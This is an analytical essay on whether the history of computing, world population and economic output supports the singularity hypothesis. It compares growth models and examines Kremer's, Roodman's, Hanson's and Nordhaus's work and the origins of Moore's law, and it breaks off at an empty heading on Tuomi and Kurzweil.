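# Does the history of computing support the singularity hypothesis?

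## The argument from history and the kinds of growth it claims

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will bring a discontinuity in human history. The idea dates from the first decades of electronic computing. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits the current use of the word to a 1983 article by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and its wide circulation to a later essay by Vinge and a 2005 book by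 the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil expects the singularity around 2045. The computer scientist Walsh (2016) notes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that Kurzweil bases this date on current trends.

Forecasters who use trends to predict a date for the singularity are arguing from history. Computing has improved at a compounding rate for a long time, and they extend the curve. How much this argument can prove depends on what the hypothesis claims and on what kind of curve the historical data follow.

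### The three parts of the hypothesis

*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) introduces a volume of essays for and against the singularity hypothesis. It describes the singularity as an event or phase that will radically change human civilization before the middle of this century. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes from it a definition of a singularity hypothesis as a prediction that a specified quantity will undergo accelerated growth and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

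For Thorstad, the quantity that grows is the general intelligence of artificial agents. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, lists quantities other writers have chosen: computations per second for a fixed sum of money, economic growth, total output of goods and services, and the rate at which energy flows through a system of a given mass. Acceleration in one of these very different quantities is not evidence of acceleration in another unless someone shows how the two are linked.

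Thorstad distinguishes two senses of "accelerated" growth. Growth rates usually refer to relative growth, the percentage change, so going from 1 to 2 is the same growth as going from 2 to 4. Less often they refer to absolute growth, the amount added, so going from 1 to 2 is the same growth as going from 2 to 3. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate per year, so it accelerates only in the absolute sense. Evidence that computing has grown exponentially therefore shows only this weaker kind of acceleration. Showing the stronger, relative kind would require evidence of superexponential growth, in which the doubling time shrinks.

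Authors differ on how large the discontinuity has to be, but most set it high. Thorstad cites Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whose minimum is a machine 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a human, and Chalmers, who considers a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Thorstad concludes that rapid growth today is not enough, because the growth has to continue while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the acceleration but not the discontinuity. Chaisson expects superintelligence but thinks that on a cosmic scale it would matter no more than earlier steps in the growth of complex systems.

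### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the argument from history runs like this:

1. Computing has grown exponentially or faster for a long time.
2. The trend will continue.
3. Machine intelligence grows with computing.
4. So machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate.

Few people state all four steps. In a talk at a conference on accelerating change, Vinge (2005) asked the audience to assume that computation would keep improving exponentially for another few decades, and said the result would be creativity and intellect surpassing those of present-day humans. He stated steps 1 and 2 openly but took step 3, from hardware to intellect, without comment. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), attributed a bolder version to what he called the Accelerating Change school, with Kurzweil as its leading advocate. In that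 version, technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so a forecaster can predict with fair precision when a technology will cross a threshold such as the creation of artificial intelligence.

Step 1 is a matter of measurement. Step 2 is a projection, and Thorstad's main worry about it is that many quantities grow rapidly for a while and then level off. The standard model of levelling off is the logistic curve, which the philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes as an exponential with a braking term:

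$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA - \frac{kA^2}{K}$$

Here *A* is the growing quantity, *k* its unhindered growth rate and *K* the ceiling. Dividing through by *A* gives a growth rate of *k*(1 − *A*/*K*). At 1 percent of its ceiling, the quantity still grows at 99 percent of the full rate, although it is fewer than seven doublings from the ceiling. Even a very good record of exponential growth therefore gives little evidence of how much room remains. Support for step 2 has to come from physics, engineering or economics rather than from the curve itself.

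Chalmers, who defends the singularity, doubts step 3. In 2010 he thought that the bottleneck on the way to AI was software, meaning finding the right algorithms, and that hardware extrapolation was "not a good guide". The phrase "grows with" is also vague. If computing grows exponentially, intelligence grows exponentially if it is proportional to computing, but only linearly if it rises with the logarithm of computing. Which of these is right depends partly on the scale used to measure intelligence.

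### Machines that improve machines

Good made a different argument in 1965. Chalmers's reconstruction has three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; it will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human; and that will soon lead to AI far more intelligent still. The continued rise in intelligence depends on Good's observation that if people can build a machine that is better than they are at building machines, then it can build one better than any that people could build, including itself, and its successor can do the same.

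None of these premises is about the past. If historians of computing found that hardware had improved with no regular trend, the argument from history would fail at step 1, but Good's argument would be unaffected. Good's argument has weak points of its own, mainly that each gain in intelligence may not add enough to the ability to make the next one. Data on twentieth-century calculating machines can't settle these, even if the data show a regular trend. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a survey of the mathematical models, Sandberg remarks that historical data of this sort can probably neither support nor dispute models of an intelligence explosion, because fitting a curve to the past presupposes that the process is already under way.

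Yudkowsky goes further and argues that the strong forms of the two arguments conflict. Anyone who extrapolates Moore's law (the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099 assumes that this AI will not change the pace of progress. That assumption contradicts the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which the AI speeds up progress.

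The two meet in one case, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion and traces to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of work by chip designers, and that AI systems as able as humans take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run on machines twice as fast, so they do two years of work in one, and the next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so speed passes every finite level within four years. Moore's law sets only the initial pace, and all the acceleration comes from faster computers speeding up their designers. History can still weaken the argument somewhat, because the argument assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work, and Ord points out that Moore's law has needed growing amounts of labour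 and capital to keep going.

### One equation for the shapes of growth

Writers on the singularity use "exponential" loosely, sometimes for anything that gets steep. Most of the shapes they have in mind come from a single equation. Let *y* be the quantity and *t* the time:

$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt} = a\,y^{b}$$

The left side is the growth rate, which is the amount added per unit of time as a fraction of the existing quantity. On the right, *a* is a positive constant that sets the pace, and *b* determines how the growth rate changes with the size of the quantity.

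If *b* is zero, *y*<sup>b</sup> equals 1 whatever the size, so the growth rate stays at *a* and growth is exponential. The doubling time is constant, at about 0.69 divided by *a*. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a 2018 Princeton CITP blog post, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the examples of a savings account growing at 1 percent a year, which doubles in about 70 years, and an economy growing at 3 percent, which doubles in about 23.

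If *b* is greater than zero, the growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, and growth is hyperbolic. To solve the equation, collect the terms in *y* on one side, integrate from the starting value *y*₀, and rearrange:

$$y(t) = y_0\left(1 - a\,b\,y_0^{\,b}\,t\right)^{-1/b}$$

The bracket shrinks as time passes. When it reaches zero the expression becomes infinite, which happens at

$$t^{*} = \frac{1}{a\,b\,y_0^{\,b}}$$

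This date is the finite-time singularity. It exists for any positive *b*, however small, though a small *b* pushes it far off.

If *b* = 1, *a* = 0.1 per year and the starting value is 1, the growth rate begins at 10 percent a year and the solution simplifies to *y* = 10/(10 − *t*). The quantity reaches 2 after 5 years, 4 after 7.5 years and 8 after 8.75 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the doubling times add up to 10 years, and at year 10 the formula gives infinity. An exponential that starts at the same 10 percent doubles every 6.9 years. It reaches only 2.7 by year 10 and needs 69 years to grow a thousandfold, compared with 9.99 years for the hyperbola.

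Double exponential growth lies between these two, and no value of *b* produces it. Its growth rate rises exponentially with time. As a function of size, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of *y* instead of a power of *y*, and a logarithm is eventually smaller than any positive power. Ord uses the case d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A* to show that growth can be faster than every exponential and still be finite at every date. Kurzweil's model of technological progress is double exponential. The table compares all three kinds of growth, each starting at 1 and growing at first by 10 percent a year. In the double exponential, the growth rate itself then rises by 10 percent a year, compounded continuously.

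| Years elapsed | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.12 | 3.06 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 2.40 | 4.05 | 8 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 20 | 7.39 | 595 | no value |

Felten writes that a literal singularity requires the doubling time to go to zero. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the double exponential meets it without having a singularity. Its first four doublings take about 5.3, 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 years, but the doubling times shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite, so the curve never reaches infinity in a finite time. The hyperbola does, because infinitely many of its doublings fit into ten years.

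Growth can also take other forms. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the curve is superexponential but neither hyperbolic nor even double exponential, and it never becomes infinite. A rising growth rate therefore doesn't prove that growth is hyperbolic, and a trend that is "faster than exponential" may or may not reach a singularity in finite time.

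### Reading a semi-log plot

Most of the historical charts in this debate are semi-log plots. The time axis is linear, but equal distances up the vertical axis represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, and every doubling has the same height. An exponential becomes a straight line, and a higher growth rate makes the line steeper. A superexponential curve bends upward. The hyperbola in the worked example doubles in 5 years, again in the next 2.5 and again in the next 1.25, and its curve approaches vertical as it nears year 10.

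The logarithmic plot also makes it clear that an exponential has no special moment, because the curve appears as a straight line. On ordinary axes, the curve seems to stay flat for a long time and then shoot up at a "knee", which people tend to place near the present. But the knee's position depends on the scale, and it moves to a later date if the same curve is redrawn with a vertical axis that covers a larger range.

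The three shapes are hard to tell apart early on because they differ in how much they bend, and any smooth curve looks nearly straight over a short enough span. After two years in the example, the exponential is just over 2 percent below the hyperbola, and the double exponential is within a fifth of one percent of it. On a semi-log plot, the early gap between the exponential and the hyperbola grows roughly with the square of the time elapsed, while the gap between the double exponential and the hyperbola grows with the cube. At year 2, a forecaster could not distinguish the three using a record with errors of a few percent. By year 9.9, the exponential has reached 2.7, the double exponential 5.4 and the hyperbola 100. A forecaster who picks the wrong curve may therefore fit the past well and miss the future by a factor of nearly forty.

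A longer record helps, but Ord shows that measurements over a finite range can neither establish nor exclude a finite-time singularity without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, because whether a curve becomes infinite depends on its behaviour at every size up to infinity. A series can also bend upward on a semi-log plot without being superexponential in any lasting sense. It may be piecewise exponential, with one straight stretch followed by a steeper one after a breakpoint. With few data points, a smooth upward curve can fit such a series well. The two interpretations lead to different forecasts, since a piecewise exponential keeps a fixed doubling time after its last breakpoint, while the doubling time on the smooth curve keeps shrinking.

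### Mathematical and technological singularities

A mathematical singularity is a point at which a function stops having a finite, well-defined value. Walsh contrasts 1/(1 − *t*), which has one at *t* = 1, with 2<sup>t</sup>, which has none. A technological singularity is a supposed event in history. Felten says that Vinge borrowed the name from mathematics, but Eden thinks it came from black holes, and that the apt comparison is with the event horizon, the boundary past which an outside observer can see nothing.

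Sandberg finds few if any people who think that progress will become infinite at a finite date. The nine meanings of "technological singularity" he lists include accelerating change, the emergence of superintelligence and a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Chalmers reserves a "very strict" sense of the term for infinite progress and does not use it. Ord is unsure whether anyone working on the models expects the infinity to happen, since they take a hyperbola to be a good description for a while and assume that it will stop matching reality some time before *t*\*. Pointing out that infinite intelligence is impossible therefore does not refute a hyperbolic model. In the worked example, the infinity at year 10 means only that the growth law has to break down before then, and the quantity could have reached 5 or 5 million when that happens.

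There is less agreement about what kind of growth a singularity requires. According to Thorstad, the most common model of an intelligence explosion is hyperbolic, because exponential growth is often too slow. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years. Thorstad contrasts this with the model in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousandfold in 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Walsh observes that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, and he defines the technological singularity that way himself. Felten thinks exponential growth is not enough for an explosion. In a follow-up post for Princeton CITP, he pointed out that a savings account grows exponentially without making its owner suddenly rich, and that a roughly ten-billion-fold improvement in computing had not fundamentally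 changed human existence.

The savings account is a weak comparison because exponential growth can be fast or slow, depending on the rate. By Thorstad's own arithmetic, a quantity that doubles every two years grows a thousandfold in twenty. But an exponential curve multiplies the quantity by the same factor every decade, so no decade stands out. Those who argue from exponential growth therefore have to look outside the curve for a discontinuity, and they usually place it at the level of human ability. Crossing that threshold can bring sudden change even without accelerating growth, as Sandberg shows with a simple model based on a sketch of Yudkowsky's. In the model, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from far below. People would see little change while the machines were well short of the human range, then a great deal in the short time the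 machines took to cross it.

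## World population and output: the first hyperbolic forecast

The best-known hyperbolic forecast was about world population, not computers. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, predicted that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 estimates of the number of people alive at dates between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted a curve to them.

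Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it fills its environment, which gives the logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed the opposite for a species that can communicate. Its members can form coalitions against nature, so larger numbers may make survival easier. They let the growth rate rise as a power of population, as in the growth equation of the previous section, and a least-squares fit gave

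$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.990}}$$

where *N* is the number of people and *t* the calendar year. This corresponds to a *b* of about 1.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population. The typical error is about 7 percent. The decimal .87 puts the infinity in mid-November, though the margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way.

The table compares the formula with the recorded population. The recorded figures up to 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993).

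| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.69 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | about 7.8 |

The formula's estimate for 2020 is 3.4 times the actual world population. The estimate is still too high, at about 15 billion, if the date of infinite population is moved to 2032, as late as the margin of error allows, and the other constants stay the same.

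The break did not show in the population total for about twenty years. In the 1960s population grew by 2.0 percent a year, faster than the formula's 1.6 percent. In the 1970s the two rates were nearly equal, and in the 1980s population grew by 1.8 percent a year, compared with the formula's 2.4 percent. But population was already ahead of the formula, so the slower growth took time to erase the difference. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a paper in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population ahead of the curve even in 1994. By 2020 the formula's growth rate had reached 14 percent a year.

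Von Foerster and colleagues thought the extrapolation modest because it went only 4 percent beyond the period their data covered. Calendar time is a poor measure of that distance, because on their formula population doubled about five times between the time of Christ and 1958 but had to double infinitely many times in the 69 years that remained. Run backwards, the same formula puts the first human 200 billion years ago, about eight times the age that astronomers then gave the universe. Von Foerster and his colleagues weren't entirely serious, and wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death".

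### More people, more ideas

The 1960 paper had a good fit and only a sketch of a cause. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in which people produce ideas and ideas support more people. It starts from output on a fixed amount of land:

$$Y = A\,p^{\alpha}$$

Here *Y* is output, *A* the level of technology, *p* population, and *α* a number below 1, so that each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Kremer makes two assumptions. One, from Malthus, is that whenever income per person rises above subsistence, population grows until income falls back. Better technology therefore leads to more people, and population grows 1/(1 − *α*) times as fast as technology. If *α* is two-thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people.

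The other assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Everyone can use an idea at once without using it up, so twice as many people means technology improves twice as fast. If *g* is research productivity per person, technology grows at the rate *gp*, and the two assumptions combine into

$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

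This is the growth equation with *b* equal to 1. In Kremer's data, which run from one million BC to 1990, each extra billion people goes with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher.

Kremer also looked for evidence that doesn't depend on a single world population series. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. If larger populations invent faster, the larger regions should have been more technologically advanced when Europeans reached the Americas. By 1500, the four regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This is encouraging, but larger landmasses also offer more plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain the same ranking. The fit is also loose, since Kremer's equation, set to match the Old World, predicts only about a sixth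 of the population density he reports for the Americas.

The demographic transition, the shift to small families as societies grow richer, broke the feedback loop between population and technology. In Kremer's fuller model, people can multiply only so fast, but the growth rate of technology keeps rising with population. Eventually technology grows faster than population, and income per person rises. Richer parents then have fewer children, because their time is worth more and they spend more on each child's education. Ideas still raise output, but they no longer lead to more people. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half.

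Kremer's model, the best explanation of the past hyperbolic growth, also predicts that this growth will end if population levels off. Technology would then grow exponentially, provided each invention improves it by a fixed percentage. If inventions get harder to build on, as the economist Charles Jones argued, a constant population produces a falling growth rate.

### How good are the ancient figures?

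Most of Kremer's figures before 1900 come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). The economic historian Timothy Guinnane thinks that no statistical result should rest on it. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), he describes its figures before 1500 as little more than guesses for most countries. For Burma, the atlas cites a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet it gives populations back to 400 BC. It gives about a third of countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for AD 1 by arguing that it fitted the exponential curve they expected.

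Kremer had considered this danger and argued that it would bias the data against his hypothesis, since a compiler who fills gaps by assuming exponential growth hides any hyperbolic growth. That is a fair answer to the suspicion that the atlas created the acceleration, but it is less helpful in deciding whether growth accelerated steadily or in jumps. If a compiler assumes a constant growth rate for the centuries without records, and good records begin in a time of fast growth, the growth rate will appear to jump where the records begin.

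Kremer got similar results from three other series, but these are less of a check than they seem. Guinnane points out that the atlas agrees with earlier world totals largely by construction. Estimates of ancient output aren't independent either, because scholars derive them mostly from population estimates. The usual figure for 10,000 BC, $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400.

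Average population growth must have sped up at some point well before the factory age, even if the estimates contain very large errors. In Kremer's table, population grows 3.6-fold between AD 1 and 1700. At that pace it would have grown about 1,800-fold in the ten thousand years before AD 1, but in the table it grows only about 42-fold, from 4 million to 170 million. Growth was uneven, though. On the same figures, population grew by about 0.14 percent a year from 1000 to 200 BC, and by less than a third of that rate in the first millennium AD, when the population was larger.

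### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

Much of the recent argument is about this unevenness. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tested the claim that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He thinks the early data are too poor to distinguish a smooth hyperbola from a few separate accelerations, such as the spread of farming and the industrial revolution. When he estimated *b* from population figures up to 1700, the plausible values ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. Because this range includes zero, the pre-industrial data are compatible with both exponential growth and considerable acceleration.

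The economist David Roodman replied that Garfinkel had used the wrong threshold, since any positive *b* is enough for a finite-time singularity. Roodman estimates *b* at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 46 percent, compared with 100 percent in Kremer's simple model. But a positive average over twelve thousand years doesn't show that the same law held throughout, and the estimate includes the industrial era, when growth jumped.

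Roodman (2020) built a model that can partly test this. It treats world output as a hyperbolic process subject to random shocks, so a plague or a lucky invention affects all later output. Roodman fitted the model to the data up to a given date, simulated the next period many times, and checked where the real outcome fell among the simulations. If the model were right, the outcomes would be spread evenly across the percentiles. Instead, as Roodman reports in a post for the funder Open Philanthropy, the values for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and the four since 1990 were all low. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model predicted, and recent growth has been slower. Roodman accepts that the accelerations may have been episodic.

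When fitted to the whole series, the model projects that output will become infinite around 2047, give or take 16 years. Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite, and takes the projection as a sign that the human economy is unstable. Recent growth has already been slower than the curve implies. Roodman also gives points on a simpler hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2047. Two of them, $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, imply growth of about 6 percent a year in 2019 and between 8 and 9 percent in 2026. The world economy doubled from 2000 to 2019, an average growth rate of 3.7 percent a year.

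Charts can make a hyperbola seem to fit the data better than it does. Roodman and von Foerster both plotted their data against the years remaining until the hyperbola reaches infinity, using logarithmic axes so that it becomes a straight line. The choice of end date changes the spacing between the latest points. A reader of the blog post *1960 the year the singularity was cancelled* moved the end date on a similar chart from 2020 to 2050 or 2100, and a straight line then passed close to recent points that had seemed to break the trend.

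A newer fit suggests the hyperbola may describe only the last few centuries. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* uses population data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and finds that growth was exponential at first, with a doubling time of roughly 2,000 years. Growth then sped up gradually and became hyperbolic only around 1700, on a curve that reaches infinity in 2030.

The economist Robin Hanson had worked out the alternative of separate jumps two decades before this exchange. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), he treats world output since two million BC as a series of exponential "modes", each of which takes over from a slower one. His preferred version has three:

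| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's growth-mode model has an average error of 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2004. The comparison is uneven, however, because Hanson's model has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has at most three. Later growth also didn't match his account. Hanson explained the doubling time of his day, about 15 years, as a stage in a slow transition towards 6.3 years, so growth should have sped up after 2000. Instead, the next doubling took 19 years.

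If growth is modelled as a series of modes instead of a hyperbola, the forecast no longer reaches infinity, but growth could still speed up suddenly. Hanson noticed that each mode had grown more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next step is similar, the economy would double about every two weeks, and he thought such a change likely within a century. The forecast rests on only three transitions, two in world output and an earlier one from the growth of animal brains. The model also doesn't explain why a new mode should begin.

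### Did the hyperbola pass to technology?

Some writers, including the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, accept that population no longer grows hyperbolically but argue that technology now does. They hold that knowledge always drove the feedback, which no longer needs a growing population to continue. If they are right, the argument from history would survive, because the acceleration would have moved to technology, the quantity that matters for machine intelligence.

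Showing that technology kept growing hyperbolically after population growth began to slow around 1970 would require a measure of technology that was chosen in advance and covers the years before and after the slowdown. The measure's growth rate would have to rise with its size, and keep rising after the slowdown. Exponential growth wouldn't be enough, since Kremer's model already predicts that for a population that has stopped growing. Something would also have to take over from people as the source of extra ideas.

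Roodman's work suggests that investment could drive accelerating growth. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, physical capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If it reinvests enough to double all four, output quadruples, because doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output and doubling technology doubles it again. With four times as much to reinvest, the economy can then triple all four, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Growth accelerates without any new discovery about how to do research. But this example assumes that investment increases labour, and the demographic transition broke that link. Machines would have to do the work of additional people to restore it.

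The data on invention don't show faster-than-exponential growth passing from population to invention. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) fits hyperbolas to both world population and world output, and its exponent for output corresponds to a *b* of 0.5, close to Roodman's figure. American patents grew very rapidly until about 1860 and roughly exponentially afterwards, so any faster-than-exponential growth in patents ended a century before it did in population. Patent counts are a crude measure of invention because they also depend on law and business strategy.

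Bellina and colleagues also warn against treating every hyperbola as the same process. In the population data, the hyperbola describes the number of people, but in lists of milestones in the history of life and culture, it describes the number of milestones per year. The running total of milestones grows far more slowly. A similar curve in another series is therefore not evidence that the series got its growth law from population.

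### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If hyperbolic growth had continued in technology, its effects should eventually reach the economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus asks what those effects would look like. He starts from the fact that very fast progress in computing need not make the whole economy grow fast, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on how easily computers can replace these other inputs.

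Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, cheaper computing leads firms to use so much more of it that its share of total costs rises. Computing comes to dominate production, and since computers help produce more computers, growth speeds up without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, computing's share of costs shrinks as it gets cheaper, and the slow-growing inputs limit overall growth. In Nordhaus's simulation, the elasticity is 1.25, information capital (computers, software and the like) improves by 10 percent a year, and growth rises sharply after about 70 years. Hanson observes in the blog post *Failed Singularity Model* that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes.

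Nordhaus applied six tests to American data:

| What Nordhaus measured | What a singularity requires | What the data showed | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between labour and capital | Above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth | Accelerating | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14 | Negative | None |
| Capital's share of national income | Rising towards 100 percent | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
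| Capital stock relative to output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative | None |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100 percent | Rising slowly | Positive | More than 100 years away |
| Unmeasured gains from computing, visible as productivity growth in other industries | Rapid growth | No broad rise up to 2014 | Negative | None |

Two of the six tests pass, both weakly. The last test addresses a common objection from Silicon Valley, that official statistics miss the benefits of digital products. If the statistics missed improvements in computers, the industries that use computers should show unexplained productivity growth, and Nordhaus found no general sign of that.

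The dates deserve less weight than the signs. Nordhaus defines a singularity as the point when the economy grows by 20 percent a year, which happens in his simulation when capital's share of income passes 80 percent. He reached 2100 by extending the recent rise in that share in a straight line. In his model, investment speeds up as growth does, which makes the share rise faster, so a straight line gives too late a date if the model is right. If the share has risen for another reason, such as housing costs, extending the line can't predict when a singularity would happen.

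The data also stop in 2014 or 2015, before firms used generative AI widely. The tests can show that computing had not produced an economic singularity by then. They are a poor guide to how soon machine intelligence could surpass people, because a new technology may take years to affect the national accounts.

Nordhaus (2021) later published the study in a journal. A forum post summarizing the work, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists somewhat different tests, including the price of capital goods and wage growth. The same two indicators point towards a singularity, again on a timescale of a century or more, while productivity and wage growth are slowing. A commenter there, who still considered a singularity before 2100 a real possibility, estimated that the past forty years of relative stagnation should delay Roodman's date by at least 20 to 40 years. The commenter reasoned that Roodman's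 model leaves out the tendency of fast growth to follow fast growth and slow growth to follow slow.

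## Moore's law: what was claimed and what chips did

The effects of computing appear late and indirectly in national accounts. Data on chips show progress in computing more directly, and Moore's law is the trend in those data that forecasters most often extend. The term "Moore's law" refers to several claims about different quantities, with doubling times ranging from one year to two. Over forty years, a quantity that doubles every year becomes about a million times as large as one that starts at the same size but doubles every two years.

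### From the cheapest chip to the most complex

In 1965 Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which carry many electronic components on one piece of silicon. His original claim, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), was about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the price of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but it also raises the share of chips that are faulty. At any given time, therefore, the cost per component is lowest at a particular number of components per chip. Moore estimated that this number was 50 in 1965, thought it had roughly doubled every year, and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

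Moore's evidence for a yearly doubling was thin. He estimated from costs that the cheapest chip size was about 10 components in 1962 and 50 in 1965, which is a doubling every 15 or 16 months. The yearly rate came from a plot of actual chips that started with a single transistor in 1959. Tuomi notes in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that Moore simply presented these chips as the cheapest of their day.

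Ten years later Moore, who had since co-founded Intel, reviewed the forecast in a conference talk, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). He looked at the most complex chips instead of the cheapest and found that their component count had doubled every year since 1959, or sixteen times. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 in this growth and finer lines for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from better circuit and device designs, which left less of the chip's surface unused. Moore thought such improvements in design could add only another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have doubled the count about every 21 months, and he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

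The latest point on Moore's chart was a new memory chip that held 16,384 bits, but his calculation needed a chip of about 64,000 components. Tuomi calls the larger chip fictive, while the historian Robert Schaller accepted that the new chip contained almost 65,000 components, or four per bit. The dispute has little effect on the growth rate, because even 16,384 components would mean fourteen doublings in sixteen years, or one every 14 months. Memories of the new chip's type proved sensitive to natural background radiation and failed commercially. As a result, according to Mollick (2006) in *Establishing Moore's Law*, the slowdown that Moore had forecast by 1980 came almost at once.

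Moore's chart also has a gap from 1965 to 1968. He explained in 1979 that he could hardly find a product from those years that came close to the potential limit. Leaving out chips well below the limit made sense on a chart of what the industry could manufacture. But in 1977 Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, reprinted the chart in *Science* as a record of circuit complexity in general, and Mollick thinks this helped create the popular belief in an unbroken trend. Most of the Intel chips Moore plotted for 1977 and 1978 had between a tenth and a thousandth of the number of components at the limit shown by his line.

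### Where the 18 months came from

| Version | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 1 year | 1,024-fold |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on the most complex chip | 2 years | 32-fold |
| Popular version, 1980s | Transistors on a chip | 18 months | about 100-fold |
| Popular versions, 1990s | Processing power of a chip, or computing power at a fixed cost | 18 months | about 100-fold |

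"I never said 18 months," Moore told an interviewer in 2000. "I said one year, and then two years." He attributed the figure to a colleague at Intel, who had combined the two-year doubling of components with the rise in clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second. Tuomi rejects this explanation because clock speeds rose only about fourfold in the first decade of personal computers. But even at that rate, a doubling every 60 months, the product of clock speed and a component count that doubles every 24 months would double about every 17 months. That product should not be treated as performance, however. In Tuomi's fit, the number of instructions per second Intel's processors could carry out grew about tenfold per decade, a doubling every three years.

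Moore's denial is accurate for component counts, but he gave figures close to 18 months for other quantities. In 1997 he expected processor performance to double every 18 to 24 months. In his 1965 article he also forecast that the cost per component would fall to a tenth within five years, which is equivalent to halving every 18 months.

DRAM chips, which serve as a computer's main working memory, did keep to the popular figure. Their capacity quadrupled every three years for two decades, according to a passage quoted in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Part of that growth came from making the chips larger. Mollick found that the number of transistors per square millimetre of DRAM doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s.

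### Tuomi's check and Kurzweil's reply

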